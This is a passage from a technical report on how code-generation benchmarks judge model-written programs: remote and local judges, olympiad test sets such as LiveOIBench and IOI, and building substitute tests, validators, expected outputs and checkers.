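Old problems can also develop faults. In about April 2025 KAN, a member of the Codeforces team, asked users to report broken problems among the more than 10,000 on the site, explaining that the team lacked the resources to look after them once a round was over. The list of possible faults included incorrect tests, incorrect official solutions and badly wrong time limits. Users reported examples of several kinds:

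- For one problem, programs that had passed during the contest now exceeded the time limit.
- For another, the published solution and a user's accepted program gave different answers to an input of only five numbers.
- For a problem with a difficulty rating of 3500, among the hardest on the site, the judge had accepted a program that simply printed the numbers from 1 to *n*.

The last of these is a false positive from an official judge. Such cases seem to be rare, and are probably rarer in a benchmark that uses only recent contests. But each repair to the tests can change a later score, and weak tests may stay in place for some time. When one user offered an input that a slow accepted program could not handle, KAN agreed that it was a fault but said that fixing weak tests would not be a priority.

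Hardware changes are easier to measure. QOJ, which supplied some of the verdicts for the first version of LiveCodeBench Pro, replaced its processor on 2 June 2025. Qingyu (2025), in *Upgrade of QOJ Judging Server*, compared 20 randomly chosen accepted programs on the old and new machines and found that run times fell by 19% on average. A program that took 2.4 seconds on the old machine would typically take about 1.9 on the new one, so it would now pass a two-second limit that it used to fail.

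A researcher can't correct for this with a single factor, because the reductions ranged from 4% to 49%. QOJ did not rejudge old submissions, and Qingyu warned that some time limits might change if the faster machine let unintended solutions through. But when Codeforces moved to new processors in 2018, a single core ran at about the same speed as before, so MikeMirzayanov left all time limits as they were.

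A researcher who relies on a remote judge can record the date of every submission and save the program, the verdict and the number of any failed test. If a later rerun gives a different score, resubmitting some of the saved programs will show whether the judge has changed.

Remote judging is still hard to improve on for small jobs, such as OpenAI's spot check of its own judge. A few hundred submissions are enough for a useful check. If a local judge and Codeforces disagree on 5% of 250 randomly chosen programs, the true disagreement rate is probably between about 2% and 8%. Under the reported cap, one account could collect all 250 verdicts in a day.

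## Using official tests that organisers publish

A researcher who needs more verdicts than a submission cap allows can choose contests whose organisers publish their tests, then run programs locally on the same inputs used in the contest. Codeforces doesn't publish the tests for its rounds, but according to Zou and colleagues, most informatics olympiads release their complete test sets.

### What the olympiads release

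The IOI is among the easiest sources to use. For the 2025 contest, the IOI website offers the tasks, test cases and solutions. The host's page, IOI 2025, puts the tasks under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution. The collection on Hugging Face covers earlier years and also holds programs that models wrote for the 2024 problems, with their scores. A researcher can rescore those programs to test a new judge before running any model.

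LiveOIBench, the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, draws on 14 olympiads. The table shows what each contributes. The difficulty scale runs to 30, and the figures are averages per problem.

| Olympiad | Contests | Problems | Tests per problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Computing Olympiad | 22 | 132 | 17 | 19.1 |
| Croatian Open Competition | 13 | 62 | 55 | 16.4 |
| Japanese Olympiad | 7 | 42 | 103 | 21.2 |
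| Canadian Computing Olympiad and its qualifiers | 6 | 32 | 63 | 13.4 |
| Open Olympiad (Russia) | 4 | 32 | 128 | 23.0 |
| Baltic Olympiad | 3 | 18 | 111 | 22.3 |
| European Girls' Olympiad | 2 | 13 | 87 | 18.5 |
| IOI | 2 | 12 | 112 | 22.8 |
| European Junior Olympiad | 2 | 12 | 55 | 12.0 |
| Romanian Master of Informatics | 2 | 12 | 37 | 23.0 |
| Central European Olympiad | 2 | 11 | 89 | 22.3 |
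| International Advanced Tournament | 2 | 11 | 78 | 23.0 |
| Nordic Olympiad | 3 | 9 | 63 | 21.9 |
| Asia-Pacific Olympiad | 2 | 5 | 59 | 21.7 |
| All | 72 | 403 | 61 | 19.0 |

Some official websites were incomplete, so the team took missing tests from CSES, a practice site. If an official solution was missing or invalid, the team used five programs that had passed every test on LibreOJ, another online judge. A row in the table therefore means the team found usable tests, though not always on the organiser's own website.

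### How LiveOIBench checks and scores

For each olympiad, Zou and colleagues wrote a crawler that collects the English statements, limits, tests, official solutions and contestants' results. Many statements existed only as PDFs, so the team used software to convert them to plain text. In a sample of 40, they found four with conversion errors, mostly in tables inside the examples, and 14 with minor formatting faults. Anyone rerunning the benchmark should use the converted statements, because a fresh conversion would give the models slightly different text.

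The team then ran the official solutions on its local judge and kept a problem only if the solution passed every test and the points added up to the right total. For interactive problems, it ran the organisers' grader alongside the solution and required full marks. It left out output-only problems, in which contestants submit answers instead of a program.

Running the official solution against the tests catches missing files, damaged tests and a judge that is too strict. It can't catch a judge that is too lenient, because that judge would accept the official solution too. Detecting this requires programs known to be wrong.

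Most olympiads divide a problem into subtasks, each with its own limits and points. *Nile*, from IOI 2024, is about carrying up to 100,000 artifacts in boats that hold one or two. Sharing a boat is cheaper, but two artifacts can share only if their weights differ by at most *D*. The program must find the lowest total cost for each of up to 100,000 values of *D*.

The problem has seven subtasks, worth 6, 13, 17, 11, 20, 15 and 18 points. The first five contain at most five values of *D*. A program that efficiently solves the problem from scratch for each value passes those five but is too slow for the last two. It earns 67 points, but would score zero on a benchmark that counts only fully accepted programs.

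LiveOIBench takes eight programs from each model and keeps the one with the highest score. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* instead count a contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions, so points from different programs can add up. If one program earns 67 points on *Nile* and another solves only the sixth subtask, for 15, LiveOIBench records 67, but a contestant who submitted both would get 82.

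The scores can be compared with human results in 46 of the 72 contests. The 22 USACO contests have no human results, so the team set its own medal thresholds. It based those for the three lower divisions, for example, on the scores needed to move up a division. In almost a third of the contests, a "gold medal" is therefore the researchers' label, not an official award.

GPT-5 was the strongest of the 34 models in the December 2025 version of the results. It fully solved 63% of the problems, outscored 82% of human contestants on average and reached the gold threshold in half the contests. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting, solved 60% and outscored 73% of contestants.

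Those models date from 2025. In October 2026, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open model, earned full marks on IOI 2026 when run in a system that repeats the steps of solving, reviewing and verifying.

Partial credit can change how models rank. GPT-OSS-120B, at its standard setting, fully solved 47.8% of the problems, compared with 44.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when partial credit counted, Gemini outscored 72% of human contestants, compared with 60% for GPT-OSS-120B.

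### What it costs to judge locally

The 403 problems have about 24,400 tests between them. If every program runs on every test, and each run takes an assumed one second, a local judge can finish in little over a day what would take 438 days at 250 submissions a day:

24,417 tests × 8 programs × 34 models ≈ 6.6 million test runs

6.6 million seconds ÷ 64 processor cores ≈ 29 hours

The assumed one second per run could be too high or too low. Many runs finish much faster, and a judge can skip the rest of a subtask after one failure, but a program stuck in a loop runs until its time limit. Running programs on every core at once can also slow them down and change the verdicts of those that finish close to the limit. The server in *Beyond the Verdict* has 32 cores (64 threads) and judges at most 30 programs at a time. With 30 running at once, the job would take about two and a half days.

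The table applies the same assumptions to other jobs on LiveOIBench's problems.

| Job | Programs | 64 cores | 250 submissions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new model, 8 programs per problem | 3,224 | 51 minutes | 13 days |
| One model with five different prompts | 16,120 | 4 hours | 64 days |
| All 34 models, run five times | 548,080 | 6 days | 6 years |
| One model, 1,000 programs per problem | 403,000 | 4.4 days | 4.4 years |

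Zou and colleagues tried five prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, and the share of problems it solved ranged only from 45.7% to 47.3%. Knowing this range helps when comparing two models whose scores differ by a point. Under a daily submission cap, the experiment would have taken two months, and a team probably would not have run it.

With a local judge, writing the programs usually takes more computing time than judging them. One of NVIDIA's olympiad models generates about 84,000 tokens (word fragments) per program. At 199 tokens a second on each graphics processor, that takes about seven minutes of processor time. Judging the program on 61 tests takes about one minute on a single ordinary CPU core.

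### How NVIDIA scored its IOI results

Ginsburg's team at NVIDIA used IOI 2025 for this kind of repeated measurement. The team's scores of 130, 291 and 468 points all come from NVIDIA's own evaluation software, but they don't all measure the same thing.

The first two figures are averages before and after specialised training, each taken over 1,000 runs with one program per problem. Each average requires 6,000 verdicts, which would take 24 days at 250 a day, and the team compared ten models.

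The 468 is the mean of five runs in which the trained model could make 50 submissions per problem, the official limit, in five rounds of ten. In each round, the model wrote up to 200 programs, and a selection procedure picked ten that differed from one another. The evaluation software returned their subtask scores, which went into the prompt for the next round along with some of the earlier programs.

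The first round alone averaged 361 points. Taking the best subtask scores from 200 independent programs, without feedback, gave 461. With feedback, the model therefore scored about the same using a quarter as many judged submissions, although it could write up to 1,000 programs per problem.

The team then used IOI 2025 to make choices about its next system, including which model's solutions to train on. It also tested a compressed version of the new model, which ran 3.7 times as fast but scored 6.6 percentage points lower on single programs. The team based so many choices on the same six problems that the final system's score on them probably overstates its ability, and a fair test needed new problems.

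The system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026 used a model with 550 billion parameters, while the one that scored 468 used a model with 30 billion, so the difference doesn't measure one model's progress. The team ran the larger system during the contest and submitted through the contestants' platform, so the contest's own judge scored its solutions. But the system was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run, so readers have only NVIDIA's account that it kept to the limits on time and internet access.

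After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the procedure five more times. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The weakest run would have scored just below the best human. The 51-point spread between these runs is larger than the live system's 37-point lead, and a single live result could not have shown that variation.

Other groups soon used the same six problems. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes an evaluation with up to five rounds of judging feedback per problem. *Beyond the Verdict* reports that programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, then revised with advice from a second model trained to find bugs, scored 390.2 points on the online judge QOJ. All these groups can label their results "IOI 2026", so readers should check the number of submissions, the feedback and the judge before comparing scores.

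### When the package is incomplete

Official tests are sometimes not enough to set up a judge. *Beyond the Verdict* introduces USACO-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can tell which programs are correct. It contains 900 programs, written by five language models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from USACO's 2026 contests. USACO had released the statements, tests and solutions for these problems, but no validators or checkers.

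The judge's built-in comparison of outputs was enough for 33 of the problems, and the other six needed custom checkers. One checker replays the keystrokes that a program prints and tests whether they produce the required text. The team also needed validators because it asks models to invent new test inputs. A researcher who runs only the official tests needs the six checkers but no validators.

The team kept a program only if it got the same score when judged a second time. Both scores came from the team's own judge, running USACO's test data, so the check shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its scores match those of USACO's own system. The team judged the accepted programs several times because run times vary.

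Even an organiser's score can change on re-evaluation if a program runs very close to a limit, according to the IOI 2025 rules. Official tests can also miss errors. *Beyond the Verdict* describes two faulty programs that passed all of USACO's tests.

Ginsburg's team ran into incomplete packages on a larger scale. It collected 22,000 training problems from 16 families of competitions and some online platforms, with official tests where available. Its software checked that known correct programs got the expected score and that known wrong ones failed. The team initially identified only 4,000 problems with tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the verdicts on its own programs.

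NVIDIA can't release the full training collection because of restrictions on redistributing other people's material. A benchmark maker who downloads tests from many organisers could have the same problem. Permission to download a file doesn't always include permission to publish it again, so the licence on the IOI 2025 tasks is valuable in itself.

### How the choice of contest affects the score

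Olympiad and Codeforces scores measure overlapping skills under different conditions. In many IOI problems, including *Nile*, the contestant writes a function that the organisers' grader calls. IOI 2025's *Grading Environment* describes sample graders that contestants can download for testing. A model used to writing complete programs can fail by adding its own input and output code, so NVIDIA uses a prompt that instructs the model not to add any.

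Two of the IOI 2026 problems required several programs, which had to share the 50 submissions. An evaluation script written for Codeforces problems would need changes before it could score them.

The source can also change which model scores higher. On single programs for IOI 2025, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% of the points and NVIDIA's smaller trained model scored 48.5%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which includes Codeforces problems and gives no partial credit, NVIDIA's model led by 71.6% to 69.5%. Ginsburg's team ran both comparisons with the same software, so different judges are unlikely to explain the reversal. The cause could be the problems, the partial credit or both.

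A model's overall score also depends on the mix of olympiads. LiveOIBench sorts its contests into four groups by difficulty. GPT-4.1 outscored 80% of human contestants in the easiest group but only 21% in the hardest. USACO and the Croatian competition supply almost half of all the problems, while the IOI supplies 3%. LiveOIBench's overall pass rate is therefore a poor measure of performance on the IOI, and a researcher interested in the hardest problems should report those contests separately.

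### Published tests and training data

Once an organiser publishes a problem with its tests and solutions, they can end up in a model's training data. Zou and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- They plotted four models' results by quarter and found no sharp change around the dates when the models' training data ended.
- They measured how predictable GPT-OSS-120B found each statement and official solution, as a sign of whether it had seen the text before. Neither measure had a significant correlation with its score (−0.02 for statements and −0.08 for solutions).
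- They compared accepted programs by GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast with the official solutions, using a plagiarism detector. The median similarity was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Grok, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- They checked whether models did better on problems whose official solutions resemble programs in CodeContests. The correlations were weak but statistically significant: 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok.

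Zou and colleagues conclude that contamination is minimal, and the low similarity makes large-scale copying of official solutions unlikely. The comparison by quarter is weaker evidence because each quarter has different contests. All four models did worse in the second quarter of 2025, after their training data ended, which could mean that contamination raised their earlier scores. The drop could also be due to the difficulty of that quarter's few problems, which all come from the Baltic Olympiad, one of the harder contests in the benchmark.

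These findings also apply only to the models the team tested. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, after every contest in that version of LiveOIBench. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did best on an IOI problem from 2022, worse on one from 2024 and worst on one from 2025. Exposure during training is one possible reason, but the comparison used only one problem from each year, so the later problems may have been harder for it.

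Zou and colleagues plan to add new contests every three to six months. The new problems help only with models whose training data ended before the contest, so researchers testing a newer model need to compare its training cutoff with the contest date of each problem.

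## Writing substitute tests when the official ones are hidden

To judge programs for Codeforces, LeetCode or recent AtCoder problems locally, a researcher has to write substitute tests, usually with help from a language model. This means generating inputs, rejecting invalid ones, computing the expected outputs and checking that the tests catch wrong programs.

The earlier problem about the largest sum of consecutive entries can serve as the example again. A list has between 1 and 200,000 entries, and each entry now lies between −1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000. Two of the faulty programs below are the earlier ones, and the 32-bit program is new:

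- The zero-start program prints 0 when every entry is negative.
- The 32-bit program uses the right method but stores its totals as 32-bit integers, which cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647.
- The slow program tries every stretch of the list and runs out of time on long ones.

| Input | Right answer | Zero-start | 32-bit | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample: 2, −3, 4, −1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
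| −4, −2, −7 | −2 | **0** | −2 | −2 |
| 1,000,000,000 three times | 3,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 | **2,000,000,000** | 3,000,000,000 |
| 1 repeated 200,000 times | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | **Time limit exceeded** |

All three pass the sample, but one fails on an unusual case, one on very large values and one on a very long list.

### Producing inputs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes CodeContests, a dataset of 13,610 problems that several later projects have tried to improve. To make new tests, DeepMind collected the ones that Codeforces displays and randomly changed their inputs, for example by raising or lowering integers or swapping characters. It stopped at 200 new tests per problem or after ten hours of processor time.

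To estimate the error rate, the team took 50 problems that one of its models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. Before the team added tests and dropped problems that had too few, 62% of accepted programs gave wrong answers. Afterwards, only 4% (2 of 50) did, but another 42% (21) were too slow, which left 27 good programs. Quan and colleagues cite these later figures.

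The "nearly 50%" false positive rate that some papers give for CodeContests combines wrong programs with slow ones. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole 46% as correct but inefficient, although four points of that are wrong programs. The rate comes from a sample of only 50, so the true share of wrong programs could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, and the share of slow ones from 29% to 56%. The programs came from a fairly small model that made up to a million attempts per problem, so it had many chances to produce a faulty program that passed.

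The slow programs probably passed because the altered tests were short. Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, which leaves room for roughly 200 single-digit entries in the example problem. A list that long has only 20,100 stretches, so the slow program finishes almost instantly. Changing a few digits doesn't make the list longer. The 32-bit program also passes unless the changes produce very large numbers.

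A researcher can instead ask a model to write the inputs directly. Because the model can read the problem statement, it may well include a list of negative numbers. It is much less likely to write out 200,000 entries without a mistake, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can't print a graph with a million vertices.

Published results show the same weakness. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reports that inputs from 15 models exposed 33% to 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 16% to 28% of those that exceeded the time limit. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 tests per problem, with inputs and outputs. Many of the tests were invalid, and the rest often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. Newer models would probably do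 better, but it is still easier to generate a long list with code than to write it out.

For this reason most recent systems ask the model for a generator, a short program that prints inputs. A generator for the example problem could take the length of the list and the range of values as settings:

```
generate length=200000 lowest=-1 highest=-1
generate length=3 lowest=1000000000 highest=1000000000
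generate length=20 lowest=-10 highest=10
```

The list of 200,000 negative entries catches the slow program and the zero-start program, and the three entries of a billion catch the 32-bit program. The random list of twenty small numbers will almost never catch any of them. A generator can produce large inputs, but a person or a model still has to choose its settings.

Jain and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write the generators of random and awkward inputs for the 235 LeetCode problems in the May 2024 version of LiveCodeBench. The prompt for random inputs includes an example with 15 short, 15 medium and 15 long lists. The prompt for awkward inputs includes lists whose entries are all equal, or alternate between 1 and the maximum. For some recent problems, the team also collected inputs on which LeetCode's judge had failed a program. The LeetCode problems have 19 tests each on average.

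He and colleagues go further with HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems. GPT-4o produces up to three kinds of input for each problem:

- It writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the samples.
- It writes a generator of random inputs. If the answer can only be one of a few values, such as "yes" or "no", it writes a separate generator for each value, because random inputs might nearly all give the same answer.
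- It describes several flawed programs, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each of those situations.

The instructions for flawed programs suit the example problem well. If the model considers a program that tries every stretch, it will include a long list in the tests, and if it considers a careless starting value, it will include negative entries. The cost is only about $0.23 per problem, or some $6,000 for the whole dataset.

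He and colleagues also measured what each kind of input adds, using programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With only the directly written inputs, precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) was 42%. Adding the random generators raised it to 65%, and adding the generators aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79%. On the hardest problems, the three figures were 8%, 48% and 56%, so with directly written inputs alone, most of the accepted programs were wrong.

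CodeContests+, which Wang and colleagues built at ByteDance, replaces the tests for 11,690 of the CodeContests problems. For each problem, a model writes one generator and about 20 commands like those above. The random numbers depend only on the text of the command, so the same command produces the same test on any machine. Other researchers can therefore recreate the tests from the generators, or create new ones by adding a meaningless label to a command. The published versions have between 25 and 98 tests per problem on average.

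### Rejecting illegal inputs

A test generator can easily produce inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as an empty list when the statement guarantees at least one entry. Programs don't have to handle such inputs to be correct, so the tests would reject some correct ones.

This was a serious problem in CodeContests, where Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were legal. Altering an input at random can turn a permitted 1 into a forbidden 0, or change the stated length of a list without changing the list. Illegal tests can affect scores by rejecting correct solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these rejections occurred instead because the problems allow several right answers.

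The damage can be hard to see in an overall figure. A test suite's true positive rate is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects. Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests had a true negative rate of at least 90% but a true positive rate of at most 10%, because they rejected nearly every program, correct or wrong.

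The usual remedy is a validator. For the example problem, it would read the stated length, check that it lies between 1 and 200,000, count the entries and check that each is within the limits. A model-written validator for a map-colouring problem in CodeContests+ is much longer, at about 200 lines, because it has to check that no country's border crosses itself and that no two countries overlap.

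Wang and colleagues have a model write the validator, and they send the validator's error messages back to the model that wrote the generator. They also run the validator on the sample inputs, which are known to be legal. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that omits a rule. If the validator for the example doesn't check the minimum length, it will accept both the sample and an empty list.

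*CodeHacker* describes a way to look for such gaps. A model writes inputs that break the rules, to see whether the validator accepts them, and unusual legal inputs, to see whether it rejects them. The validator is corrected after each failure. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones where the rule is difficult to check, such as a promise that a graph contains a route visiting every vertex exactly once.

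On a sample of 2,000 problems, these improved validators accepted 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests, 97.3% of those in HardTests and 99.7% of those in CodeContests+. Wang and colleagues' own validators had accepted every test in CodeContests+, including the roughly one in 300 that the improved validators rejected.

Removing illegal inputs can make a test suite look slightly worse. When CodeHacker removed them from the tests for 1,000 CodeContests+ problems with special judges, the true negative rate fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. A few wrong programs had failed only because an illegal input crashed them, and the legal tests didn't catch their mistakes.

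In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger guarantee for 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. They write the input rules in a formal language and require a computer-checked proof that the generator's inputs always follow them. The generator can then produce an illegal input only if the formal rules differ from the problem statement, and at least two experts reviewed each problem. But the team left out problems that need decimal arithmetic or certain common data structures, because its proof tool doesn't support them.

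### Computing the expected outputs

A model that writes a test input can also write the expected output, but that output may be wrong, in which case the test rejects every correct program. Most systems therefore run a known solution on the input and save its output as the expected one. Accepted human programs are usually available for old contest problems. He et al. found at least one for 68% of the problems they collected and dropped the rest.

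CodeContests+ uses a single trusted solution, which works well if that solution is correct. But suppose the official tests for the example problem contained no large values and the site accepted the 32-bit program. A researcher who trusted that program would save 2,000,000,000 as the answer for three entries of a billion, and every correct program would then fail that test.

Comparing several solutions reduces this risk. The AlphaCode team kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. This strict rule discards some useful tests. If one of the 30 solutions has a rare bug, an input that reveals it causes a disagreement, so the team discards an input that could have caught the same bug in a model's program.

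HardTests has a looser rule. It runs up to eight accepted programs and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. One faulty program can't spoil the tests, but two with the same bug could. Shared bugs should be rare among programs that have passed the official tests, though programmers sometimes copy one another's solutions.

Comparing outputs also fails for problems with several right answers, which need a checker to do a custom comparison. He et al. had a model write this comparison for the 25.4% of their problems that needed one.

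If no accepted program is available, a researcher can write a brute-force solution, which is slow but simple enough to trust. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes one such system, ALGO, which prompts a model for both an input generator and a brute-force solution. The slow program in the example can serve as the brute-force solution because it can answer thousands of short lists in seconds, even though it can't finish a list of 200,000 entries. If a fast program gives the same answers on all the short lists, the researcher has good reason to trust it on long lists too.

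The comparison reveals the bug only if some of the short lists contain very large numbers. The 32-bit program agrees with the slow one on every short list of small numbers, so a researcher who tried only those would trust it.

*AutoCode* uses brute-force comparison for newly invented problems, which have no accepted solutions, and reports that 94% of the problems that passed its automatic checks were correct. VeriContest takes its expected outputs from programs that the original site accepted and that have a computer-checked proof of correctness. This is the strongest source of expected outputs among these systems, but the proofs took a lot of work. Experts wrote the first 91 by hand, and the team discarded problems that an AI system and then a human expert could not prove in about 20 minutes each.

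### Selecting tests that catch wrong programs

A test suite can be weak even if its inputs are legal and its outputs are correct. A researcher can measure how weak by running it on programs whose official verdicts are known. Wang and colleagues did this with 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems. They counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The largest version of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. Even the smallest version had over 80% more, with a quarter as many tests per problem.

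The check needs far more computing power than writing the tests. It took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores, but a researcher with a few hundred problems and a few dozen programs for each could run it on one server.

The official verdicts are sometimes wrong too. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study that ran extra random tests on AtCoder submissions and found misjudged programs for 43.1% of the problems.

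The programs used to check a test suite also affect how good it looks. HardTests found that 14.9% of wrong human programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 30.0% of wrong programs written by three language models. A suite with few large inputs will therefore look better when a researcher checks it with human programs than it will perform on a model's. The paper's other results support this. Its tests had higher precision than those of an older dataset, TACO, for all three models' programs, but slightly lower precision for human programs (79% against 81%).

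Precision also depends on how good the programs were to begin with. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and rejects 99% of wrong ones:

- A strong model writes 1,000 programs and 500 are correct. About 5 wrong ones pass, so 99% of the accepted programs are correct.
- A weak model writes 1,000 programs and 10 are correct. About 10 wrong ones pass, so only half of the accepted programs are correct.

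This probably helps explain why the same HardTests suite had 82% precision on the hardest problems for GPT-4o's programs and 56% for the small Qwen model's. True positive and true negative rates depend much less on the model's success rate, so they are better for comparing test suites. Researchers can also use them to correct a score.

#### Why more random tests stop helping

The simplest response to a weak suite is to run the generator again. Ma and colleagues show that this soon stops working, because tests from one generator tend to catch the same programs. They treat *n* overlapping tests as equal to a smaller number of independent ones:

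effective number of tests ≈ *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how much the tests overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a single test catches a wrong program with probability *p*, the share of wrong programs caught can't rise much above

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1, 100 tests catch about 87% of wrong programs, 1,000 catch 89%, and the limit is just over 89%. The formula is only an approximation, but the detection rates that Ma and colleagues measured level off in the same way. In the zero-start example, random lists of twenty numbers almost always contain a positive entry, so going from 100 tests to 1,000 barely improves the chance of catching the faulty program.

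This weakness affects published scores. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. At that rate, a model that appears to solve 30% of the hard LeetCode problems solves about 18%. So the stable scores that Jain and colleagues found beyond about twenty tests don't show that the tests were strong enough.

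Ma and colleagues' own method, SAGA, gives a model both correct and incorrect human-written programs before it writes the tests. The resulting tests caught 90.6% of wrong programs, but they caught every known wrong program for only 32.6% of the problems.

#### Using the failures as feedback

In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run the tests on known programs while still writing them. GPT-5 writes a test generator, and the system runs the tests on pools of correct and wrong programs. It then shows GPT-5 which correct programs failed and which wrong ones passed. In the example, GPT-5 would be shown that the zero-start program had passed, identify the cause, and add a list of negative numbers. The process stops when the tests accept 95% of correct programs and reject 90% of wrong ones, or after three rounds of changes.

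The true positive rate rose from 86.0% to 89.4% over the three rounds, and the true negative rate from 89.4% to 90.9%. The gains are modest, and the final tests still reject more than one in ten correct programs. The figures may also be too favourable, because Cai and colleagues measured them on the entire pool of about 11 million programs, which seems to be the same pool that guided the changes. A fairer check would hold back some programs until the tests were finished.

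CodeHacker attacks one program at a time. It found about 6,000 programs that the CodeContests+ tests accepted but the official verdict marked as wrong. For each one, a model reads the code, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes a generator for an input that should break it. With the 32-bit program, the model would see the variable's type and try a few very large entries. An attack counts only if the input is legal, the reference solution handles it and the target program fails.

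The strongest model in the study, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of its targets. With reasoning turned off, it broke only 23.8%, so finding these inputs takes more than knowing a list of common mistakes. Adding the successful attacks to CodeContests+ raised its true negative rate from about 85% to 96%. Much of that gain comes from catching the programs the attacks were designed to break.

The effect on new programs is a better guide to what a benchmark would gain from stronger tests. Scores for five model configurations fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points under those tests. Gemini 3.0 Flash had led GPT-5 Mini 78.6% to 78.4%, but now trailed it 76.5% to 76.7%. Gaps that small don't show which model is better, but the order in a published table would have changed.

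#### Why published error rates disagree

Cai and colleagues and the CodeHacker team both measured three of the same datasets and got very different results. The table gives true positive and true negative rates in percent. The CodeHacker figures are for problems without special judges, and Cai and colleagues' CodeContests+ figures are for the largest version of that dataset.

| Tests | Correct accepted: Cai and colleagues | Correct accepted: *CodeHacker* | Wrong rejected: Cai and colleagues | Wrong rejected: *CodeHacker* |
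|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2 | 99.0 | 81.5 | 76.3 |
| HardTests | 68.1 | 98.3 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| CodeContests+ | 83.8 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 85.7 |

HardTests appears to reject almost a third of correct programs in one study and fewer than 2% in the other. CodeHacker removed illegal inputs first, used only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' compiler settings. It also reported results separately for problems that need special judges, where HardTests accepted 86.6% of correct programs. Each of these choices can raise the share of correct programs that pass, and removing illegal inputs can also lower the share of wrong programs that fail. Researchers who download one of these datasets should therefore remeasure its error rates on the judge they will use.

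### Why line coverage is weak evidence

Some test suites come with a different measure of quality, line coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. VeriContest has 246.4 ordinary tests per problem on average, and they cover 99.60% of the lines in its verified solutions. This sounds thorough, but the example problem shows how little it guarantees. Here is a correct solution:

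```
best = first entry
total = 0
for each entry x:
    total = total + x
    if total > best:
        best = total
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
print best
```

The sample list 2, −3, 4, −1, 2 runs every one of these lines. The total drops below zero after the second entry, which triggers the reset, and sets a new best at the third and fifth. A test suite containing only the sample would therefore have 100% line coverage and still accept all three faulty programs.

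Coverage measures which lines run, but the mistakes in the example depend on the data those lines process. A list with values around a billion can run the same lines as a list with small values, and a list of 200,000 entries runs them more often. Xie and colleagues also measure coverage on the correct solution, while a benchmark has to judge programs nobody has seen yet. If a model's program omits a special case, it has no line for that case to cover.

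Low coverage would still be a useful warning that the tests never reach part of the solution. But *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) notes that researchers already consider line coverage alone insufficient to judge how strong tests are.

VeriContest also has a median of 2,610 "negative" tests per problem, each pairing a legal input with a wrong output. These tests check whether a formal description of the problem is complete, and they exposed 60 incomplete descriptions while the team was building the benchmark. They don't measure how many wrong programs the ordinary tests would accept, so the best model's score of 97.51% for writing code from the problem statements could include some false positives. Submitting a sample of its accepted programs to LeetCode and Codeforces would give an estimate of how many.

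## Rebuilding checkers, interactors and time limits

Besides test inputs and expected outputs, a local judge needs checkers, interactors, and time and memory limits that suit the machine.

### Checkers

An old Codeforces problem called *Phone Numbers* shows what a checker does. The input is a string of 2 to 100 digits, and the program must split it into groups of two or three digits with hyphens between them. The input 1234567 has three correct outputs:

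- 12-34-567
- 12-345-67
- 123-45-67

If the expected output is the first one, a judge that compares text will reject a program that prints either of the others. Storing every correct output would work for a seven-digit string, but a 100-digit string has about 670 billion correct splits.

A checker instead tests the output against the rules in the problem statement. For *Phone Numbers*, it needs no expected output. It confirms that the output contains only digits and hyphens, that every group has two or three digits, and that removing the hyphens gives back the input.

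Some checkers need a reference answer. If the problem asked for the smallest number of groups, the checker would also need that number, which it could take from a trusted solution's output. A prompt in *Solvita* (2026) tells a model to write checkers that never read a reference answer and instead compute the answer by brute force if necessary. Brute force is practical only for small tests. Problems with decimal answers need a tolerance, such as one part in a million, and some problems accept "YES" as well as "Yes".

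#### Finding the problems that need one

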